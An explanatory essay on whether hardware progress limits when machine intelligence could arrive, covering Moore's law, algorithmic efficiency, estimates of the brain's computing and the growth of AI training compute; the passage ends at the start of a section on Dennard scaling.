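# Does hardware progress limit how soon machine intelligence could arrive?

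## What would it mean for hardware to limit the date?

Machine intelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Since at least the 1990s, forecasters have tried to date its arrival by estimating how much computing power it would need and when computers would supply that much. In *Power and Presence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec says that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Part of the method's appeal is that hardware has improved along regular curves for decades, while there is no such curve for predicting new ideas.

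The best known of these curves is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches that carry out logic) on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the name for several other trends, some of which ended long ago. The word "limit" also has more than one meaning. It could mean that machine intelligence cannot come before a certain computer exists, or that it will come soon afterwards, and evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the other.

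### What Moore observed

An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon onto which a manufacturer prints transistors, resistors and other components. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, examined the cost of making one in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). In a simple circuit, adding components lowers the cost of each one, because the silicon and its package cost much the same however many they hold. Past a certain point, flaws ruin more of the finished circuits and the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected the rate to hold for at least ten years, bringing the number to 65,000 by 1975. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*,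 counts only four real data points on Moore's graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965.

The forecast held, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. The complexity of the most complex circuits had grown by a factor of about 65,000 since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design that wasted less of the chip's surface on wiring and insulation. Little room remained for such savings, which he thought might yield one more factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law.

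The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's law, describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Brooks explains that every maker of memory chips knew from the curve when customers would expect the next size, and so when to have it ready. Companies keep the trend going by paying for it, so it can slow down when they stop.

### Several trends under one name

According to Asterisk magazine's 2023 essay *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose along with transistor counts for decades but has been flat since 2004. Chip makers responded by putting several processors on one chip. Brooks points out that this speeds up only work that can be split into parts. But the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, splits very well. By the essay's figures, the cost of a transistor stopped falling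 in 2011. Moore's law stalled then by his original criterion, the cheapest circuit, even though the number of transistors on the best chips kept rising.

Price-performance is the amount of calculation that a dollar of hardware buys. Calculation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year. It can improve even when the cost of a transistor stays the same, because a good design gets more arithmetic out of the same number of transistors. For example, Google's third-generation TPU, a chip specialised for AI, had two to four times the FLOP/s of Nvidia's V100, a widely used rival, even though the TPU was made with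 a coarser manufacturing process.

Calculations per dollar matter more than components per chip for estimating when machine intelligence could arrive. Brooks objects when people plot calculations per dollar as proof that Moore's law is still alive, and he calls the change of measure "a bit of a sleight of hand". He has a point about the name, because Moore's law describes components per chip.

Compute, the amount of calculation available or used, is a different quantity again. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that goes into training one model. The Asterisk essay gives it as a product:

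training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of that peak in actual use

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as about 10^15 FLOP/s and its price as about $30,000. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed would deliver roughly 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This total depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, how long they run, and the fraction of peak speed they reach. Only the peak speed depends directly on Moore's law. A company that buys ten times as many chips of the same design gets close to ten times the compute without any progress in hardware.

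### What better algorithms add

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same result with less compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Researchers can also measure how much more capable models become when compute is held fixed, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. Forecasts of when machine intelligence could arrive mostly use the savings in compute, because hardware is measured in the same unit.

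Effective compute combines the two sources of progress by multiplying compute by the gain from algorithms since some base year. For the AlexNet task, one FLOP in 2019 achieved as much as 44 FLOP in 2012. In *GATE*, a better algorithm makes every installed chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only those who buy new chips.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that effective compute is always relative to a chosen test of performance, and that a poor choice can give a false sense that the figure covers everything. Researchers have measured algorithmic gains on tasks such as labelling images and predicting text. Forecasters of machine intelligence need the gain on nearly all intellectual work, which nobody can measure yet, so they have to assume that the measured gains carry over.

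### Earliest date, latest date and pace

The claim that hardware limits the date may mean that hardware is necessary. Machine intelligence needs some minimum amount of compute, so the date when that amount becomes available is the earliest it could arrive. Since every program needs some computer, this claim is informative only if its author names an amount. The claim may instead mean that hardware is sufficient, so that once enough compute exists, everything else needed follows with little delay. Hardware then sets a latest date. Or the claim may mean only that faster growth in hardware would bring the date nearer and slower growth would push it back.

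Each of these can hold while the others fail. Suppose the necessary compute has existed since 2015, but researchers lack one insight that no experiment on a computer would bring closer. Then hardware did set an earliest date, which has passed. But hardware alone has not been enough to produce machine intelligence, and doubling it tomorrow would not make machine intelligence arrive sooner. This state, in which enough hardware exists and only the software is missing, is usually called a hardware overhang.

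Suppose that a crude method would certainly work on the computers of 2060, but that in 2035 a mathematician finds a shortcut that runs on an old laptop. The computers of 2060 would have been sufficient but not necessary. If chips had improved a little faster or slower, the mathematician would still have finished in 2035.

Hardware could affect the pace of research without there being a minimum amount that machine intelligence requires or an amount that guarantees it. For example, if research is a long series of experiments, each with a small chance of success, more compute lets researchers run more experiments in the same time, which shortens the expected wait. But the first experiment could succeed on very little hardware, and no number of experiments guarantees success.

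Forecasters have relied on different claims about hardware, sometimes within one argument. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, which is a claim about pace. He then predicted that hardware to match the brain would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. That prediction gives a date for machine intelligence only if the hardware is sufficient. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated software as a separate step, asking both when computers would match the brain's processing power and how people might create the programs to run on them.

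The pace claim has some support from AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them and asked some to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of one input. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computing had fallen half as much, and less if funding, data, researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. The differences were modest, however, and Grace and colleagues read the result as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, since surprisingly many answered that none or all of the progress would have been lost. These opinions about the past bear only on pace, since a respondent could rank cheaper computing first and still believe that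 no amount of computing will be enough.

### The arrival formula

Most forecasts that start from hardware share one piece of arithmetic. Let C(t) be the raw compute of the largest training run in year t, and let A(t) be the gain from better algorithms since the base year. Let R be the compute that machine intelligence would require with the algorithms of the base year. Machine intelligence arrives when

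A(t) × C(t) = R

The left side is effective compute. If it grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is the number of yearly multiplications needed to close the gap:

years left = log(R / present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a millionfold gap closes in about 5.6 years. Closing it would take 10 years with compute growth alone and 12.6 with algorithmic progress alone. If compute only doubled every two years, as transistor counts do under Moore's law, and algorithms stood still, it would take 40 years. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how far off a forecast can be when the forecaster mistakes Moore's law for the growth rate of AI's total compute.

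The forecast date depends on the logarithm of R, so even a large error in R shifts it only slightly. With growth of 12 times a year, an estimate of R that is ten times too low makes the forecast 11 months too early. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they build up over the whole wait.

Using the formula also means assuming answers to questions the previous examples left open. Under the formula, raw compute equal to R is sufficient, even if algorithms stop improving. Hardware always affects the pace, but no fixed amount of raw compute is necessary, because better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. The exception is if algorithms reach a limit on how much they can improve, and *GATE* includes such a limit.

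Tom Davidson (2023) states the sufficiency assumption explicitly in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the ideas of 2020, given a few years for experts to experiment with it. He defines AGI as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Among the limits he lists are that his framework leaves out data and ignores delays in deploying systems. Anyone who thinks machine intelligence needs a new kind of algorithm that extra compute cannot replace will reject the sufficiency assumption, and without it the formula gives no date.

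Davidson splits C(t) further, into FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so that a forecaster can treat better chips and bigger budgets separately. His calculation covers the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AGI. He estimates this gap at four orders of magnitude but considers anything from one to eight plausible. Crossing it at half an order of magnitude a year takes eight years. A fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to about 12 years, and letting AI speed up research and the economy along the way shortens it to about five. The simulations use the same gap but let the growth rate vary, whereas the simple formula holds it constant.

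R is not quite a single number either, because developers can also spend compute on inference, which means running a finished model, for instance by letting it try many answers and keeping the best. *GATE* estimates that running a model with 100 times the compute can replace a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute, but that this substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude.

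### Shocks from outside AI

An unrelated shock is an event with causes outside AI that disrupts technological progress, such as a war over territory, a pandemic or a depression. It can affect the terms of the formula by destroying existing chips, slowing purchases of new ones, or taking researchers away from work on algorithms.

A pause that people choose because of AI becomes more likely as machine intelligence seems to get closer. For example, a company might stop training a model that has behaved dangerously, or governments might agree to cap training compute. The likelihood of a pandemic doesn't depend on the state of AI, so a forecaster can estimate it from history. Some cases fall between the two. A war over an island with chip factories is an unrelated shock if the dispute is about sovereignty, but not if a government attacks to stop a rival's AI programme. A slump that begins with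 the collapse of AI companies is not unrelated either.

Many published dates are conditional on such events not happening. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* sets aside economic collapse and global nuclear war. Respondents to the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues used the same words when they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They did not include the condition in their question about the automation of every occupation, for which the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

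Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible reason for the gap of nearly 70 years. But the questions also differed in other ways. Respondents to the occupations question had first thought through particular jobs, and some may have been thinking of when AI would actually be adopted, which takes longer than making it feasible. Grace and colleagues did not ask the same question with and without the condition, so their results cannot show how many years, if any, respondents were allowing for wars and slumps.

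## How much computing would machine intelligence need?

The arrival formula can't give a date without a value for R, the compute that machine intelligence would require. The human brain is the only system known to do all the intellectual work people do, so most estimates of R start there. Researchers usually begin by estimating how fast a computer would have to be, in FLOP/s, to do what a brain does each second. That is the speed needed to run a finished system. Training the system takes a total number of FLOP, and estimating that total from the speed requires further assumptions.

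### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec started from it because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or motion in one patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes ten such images a second, and that a robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

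1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up from the retina gives an estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. An instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

This comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each one.

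Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a thousandth would have implied a very different figure for the whole brain.

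Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also open to argument. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, finds that the multiplier could be anything from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, connections or energy use.

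Carlsmith also objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in lighting. Neural networks that more fully predict the retina's output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on this result because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

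### Simulating a brain part by part

Moravec assumed that programmers would find efficient ways to do what the brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computing would be needed without that assumption. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model so faithful that it behaves essentially as the original would. The builders would need to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence.

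The cost depends on what counts as a part. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail and estimated most of the costs by multiplying the number of parts by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second. At the level of electrophysiology, for instance, the model divides neurons into small compartments and tracks the electrical state of each:

10^15 compartments × 10^3 FLOP × 10^4 updates per second = 10^22 FLOP/s

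| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Firing of individual neurons and the state of their connections | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of compartments within neurons | 10^22 |
| The same, plus concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters | 10^25 |
| The same, plus concentrations of proteins | 10^26 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

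Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford on how much detail an emulation would need. Most answers fell between individual neurons and chemical concentrations, which would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes, which would require 10^27 FLOP/s or more.

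The approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a level below which finer details don't matter to how the larger parts behave. For example, a programmer can reproduce what an old computer did from the bits in its memory without modelling the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

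The range has narrowed little since. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), Niccolo Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Randal Koene, who attended the Oxford workshop, explains part of the difficulty in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says the 2007 paper behind the workshop concentrated on recording the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown component does. Until researchers solve that problem, they cannot tell which details an emulation can leave out.

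A 2005 experiment shows that raw computing may achieve little by itself. Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons with 10^15 connections, roughly the numbers in a human brain, on a cluster of 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. He lacked the memory to store the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this makes the model a poor basis for emulation, which depends on the wiring of an actual brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude on their report's *Press & Media* page that the main obstacle to better emulations is experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

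### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith investigated this question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asks what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. A system could meet this standard without reproducing anyone's memories or personality, so it may need much less detail than a brain emulation.

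Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the signals that brain cells send one another. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike travels to its synapses, the junctions where it can affect other neurons. Carlsmith takes the brain to have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average neuron to fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Spikes therefore reach synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times per second. A simple model of what one such arrival does to the next neuron costs about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated:

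(10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Modelling whether each neuron fires requires additional computing in the same range. Carlsmith thinks learning probably falls in that range too, though he is less sure. He also expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add comparatively little.

Much of the gap between this range and the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for simulating individual neurons comes from how often each estimate counts operations. Sandberg and Bostrom's simulation updates its parts a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened. Carlsmith counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is at most about once a second at the firing rates he uses. Estimates that count signals this way depend on the assumed firing rate. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of about 10^17 operations per second assumed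 100 signals per second at each synapse.

The functional method generalises what Moravec did with the retina. It estimates the computing needed to match a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith applies it to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then supposes that matching people fully would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which is itself 1% to 10% of the brain by number of neurons. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", but the result gives no sign that the mechanistic range is far too low.

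Another approach, the limit method, uses physics to look for an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. This figure is not a guaranteed upper limit, because standard FLOP erase bits and the brain need not work that way. In theory, a machine could carry out very complicated calculations while erasing almost no bits. Carlsmith still doubts that matching the brain would take more than this many FLOP/s, partly because several experts were confident that it would take far fewer.

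The communication method compares how much information brains and computers can move. Carlsmith describes two estimates that use this method but had not checked them. One suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within his range, as a unit of measurement, but does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

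Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed is roughly the peak speed of a single H100, a $30,000 Nvidia chip. If he is right, hardware fast enough to run machine intelligence is already on sale, although the system would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

### Thirty years of learning

A computer powerful enough to run machine intelligence would still need a program to run. In current AI, developers produce the program by training, which can take much more computing than a single use of the result. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

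The brain suggests a simple estimate of the training cost. A person learns to do skilled work in about 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure, the total comes to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about three days to match the total computation of a 30-year-old's brain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times that total, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Yet GPT-4 fell short of doing nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

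The estimate for the brain may be too low. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives a 30-year total of between 10^22 FLOP, a two-thousandth of what was used to train GPT-4, and 10^26 FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the total would be 10^30 FLOP, or 50,000 times GPT-4's. A true figure near the top of the range or above it could therefore explain GPT-4's shortcomings, but they are weak evidence for such a figure because there are other explanations.

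People may learn by a method that AI researchers have not found. Moravec notes that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, while the brain has 100 billion neurons, so genes cannot specify each neuron's connections. But a few billion bits could easily hold a very good learning procedure, which every baby would inherit without doing any computing to find it. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, similarly thought in the early 1970s that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. AI researchers' computers at the time ran at about a million instructions per second.

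If McCarthy was right about the missing ideas, the R in the arrival formula differs from 10^24 FLOP. R assumes the algorithms of some base year, while the 10^24 figure for a human lifetime assumes the brain's algorithms. If the brain learns a thousand times more efficiently than the base year's programs, for example, R is 10^27 FLOP. A forecaster who starts from the brain has to guess this ratio, because neuroscience does not provide it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, had to make such a guess in a forecast based on similar brain figures.

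Perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough without the right experience, either. A child acts on the world and sees what happens, while GPT-4 learned mostly from material that people had already written. Some skills might require data that nobody has collected, such as a record of everything an engineer tried during a long project, including what failed. More computation on existing text might not make up for the missing data. As Carlsmith says, the hardware to run a system can exist while the resources to train it, including data, remain far out of reach.

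### A far higher estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that even running such a system will probably cost too much for decades. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They were answering an essay contest that defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so they do not count a system that works but costs too much. They set the limit at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person.

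The cost of matching the brain's computing depends heavily on how much computing the brain is estimated to do. A $30,000 H100 used constantly for four years costs about 86 cents an hour, excluding electricity. If the brain's computing is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, matching it would therefore cost less than a dollar an hour. At 10^20 FLOP/s, it would take 100,000 chips and cost about $86,000 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years, which would reduce that cost to $860 an hour, still 34 times too high.

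"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" allows that AGI might need far less computing than a brain, since engineers work under fewer constraints than evolution did, or far more, since first versions tend to be crude. The paper gives an 80% chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's in either direction. Combining this uncertainty with its hardware forecast, it estimates a 16% chance that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043, provided that the algorithms exist by then.

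Critics of the essay replied that AI already matches biology at some tasks with far less compute than these figures imply. Carlsmith's numbers for vision allow a rough check. If the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and the visual cortex accounts for 1% to 10% of it, the visual cortex performs 10^18 to 10^20. Suppose again that recognising pictures takes up 1% of that, or 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and that a network would need 100 times EfficientNet-B2's 10^10 to match people at it. The network would still use between 10,000 and a million times less compute than the brain uses to recognise pictures.

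The same argument applies to movement. An estimate of 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain implies about a billion FLOP/s per neuron. Robots can walk and grasp objects using networks of a few hundred thousand artificial neurons, not many more neurons than an insect has, and each artificial neuron uses a tiny fraction of that computation. The critics judge such robots to be about as competent as insects. If biological neurons did a billion useful operations a second, the robots ought to perform far worse than insects.

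This evidence weakens the 16% figure more than it weakens the estimate for the brain. Neurons might well carry out 10^20 operations a second, counting all their chemistry, while engineers get the same results with fewer operations. A reduction of 10,000 times or more, as in the vision example, would put AGI's computing needs at or below the bottom of the range to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign an 80% probability. However, researchers already have good methods for vision and movement. Planning a year's research may not allow similar reductions, and until a program can do it as well as a person, nobody can compare how much computing each needs.

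### The brain as a floor or a ceiling

Carlsmith compares his task to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when only one bridge exists. Counting that bridge's bricks shows how many would be enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, no figure for the brain's computing can set a minimum for machine intelligence. Establishing a minimum would require proof that every method that uses less computing fails. Pocket calculators, for example, do long division with a tiny fraction of the computing in a human brain.

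The brain is better evidence of an upper bound on the computing needed to run a finished system. Since brains work, a computer that reproduced everything relevant in one would work too, unless the brain does something that no computer can. The bound could be 10^15 FLOP/s or 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on which details are relevant. It applies only once the right program exists.

The 30-year total of 10^24 FLOP is not a ceiling on training in the same sense. It covers one person's learning and leaves out the long process that produced a brain able to learn so well. To include that process, one can count the computing done by nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Most animals are tiny, so suppose that 10^21 creatures the size of small worms are alive at any time, each with a nervous system worth 10^4 FLOP/s. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, they would perform

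10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^41 FLOP

This estimate is about 10^16 times the training compute of GPT-4. Its inputs are guesses, and changing them could move it by several powers of ten.

Even this high total could be too low. It leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and the surroundings they would adapt to. Evolution on Earth may also have been lucky. Intelligent observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet however unlikely that was, so its evolution here does not show that a second attempt would succeed. On the other hand, engineers can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favoured it only where it helped animals to survive and breed. Engineers can also start from existing algorithms, and such a search could take far less than 10^41 FLOP.

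## Is Moore's law what has made AI's computing grow?

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles about every five months, while transistor counts double every two years under Moore's law. Most of the growth comes from companies spending more on each training run, because better chips cannot account for growth that fast.

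### Ten years of growth

A company's budget and the price-performance of its chips together determine how much compute it gets:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Suppose price-performance doubles every two years, in step with Moore's law. Over ten years it rises by 2^5, or 32 times. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by 5^10, or almost 10 million times, so spending would have to rise about 300,000 times to make up the difference. Because the two factors multiply, we can compare their shares on a log scale. Better hardware per dollar accounts for about a fifth of the growth, since the logarithm of 32 is 22% of the logarithm of 10 million.

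Measured figures can now replace the assumed two years. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusting for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI had used an earlier estimate of 35% a year in a study of training times.

| Growth in price-performance | Per year | Over ten years | Share of fivefold yearly growth |
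|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 1.41× | 32× | 22% |
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate | 1.35× | 20× | 19% |
| Epoch AI's current estimate | 1.49× | 54× | 25% |
| Low end of the current estimate | 1.36× | 22× | 19% |
| High end of the current estimate | 1.66× | 159× | 31% |

With the current estimate, better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in AI's computing. Spending must then have risen about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold for the cost of training, although the series cover different periods.

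Three years is a short time to measure a trend, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast. Its price-performance is therefore 37 times as high, a gain of nearly 50% a year.

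Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. Part of the difference is that Google pays its manufacturing partners roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia cut its prices, price-performance would rise without any technical progress.

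### More chips, running for longer

The same growth can also be divided into the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 these have grown by factors of 1.41, 1.69 and 1.53 a year. On a log scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%. Companies pay for both extra chips and longer runs, so the last two factors are largely two parts of spending.

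Data centres provide a check that does not depend on chip prices. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or about 2.3-fold a year. The remaining growth, about 1.4-fold a year, came from more computing per watt, which therefore accounts for 30% of the growth in capacity. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold each year, so more efficient chips supplied about a fifth of that growth.

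Running time cannot keep growing at this rate. A company that wants to finish a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, but it then has to use older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, a run of T years yields effective compute proportional to T × g^(−T). This is highest when

T = 1 ÷ ln g

In its study of training times, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, which makes g about 4. The best length for a training run is then 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and at that rate would reach this length in about May 2027 (90% confidence interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If they then stopped getting longer and companies did not buy extra chips to compensate, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of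 fivefold.

### Arithmetic with fewer digits

Chips can also do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits. AI developers normally used 32 bits per number in the past. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, which sped up arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. More recent chips also support 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* warns that rounding errors can build up over billions of operations and make the model worse.

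Tensor cores and shorter number formats have made AI chips much faster. An H100 does about 7 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers without its tensor cores, and about 10^15 on 16-bit numbers with them, roughly 15 times as many on the same chip. According to Epoch AI, these two features account for about half of the improvement in AI chips' speed since they were introduced.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the models that use the most compute had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At those rates, each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much compute as the year before, which would account for 40% of the growth. This older estimate may give spending a smaller role partly because developers moved to 16-bit tensor cores during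 those years, a gain they can make only once.

Further cuts in precision have so far brought smaller gains. In theory, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. But in NVIDIA's own tests, training with 8-bit numbers was 1.33 times as fast as with 16-bit numbers, and training mostly with 4-bit numbers was 1.59 times as fast. New formats also take three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). Epoch AI expects 8-bit training to become standard by about 2028 but is unsure about 4-bit training.

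A 1.33-fold gain spread over four years adds about 7% a year. This would come on top of the 49%, because Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the bit length of the numbers used. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score.

### Chips in 2026

For decades, transistors used less power as they shrank. Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%. It then takes up half the area, needs about a third of the energy to switch and can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power use halves, so a chip can hold twice as many transistors, all running faster, without giving off more heat. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, the engineer who described it in the 1970s.

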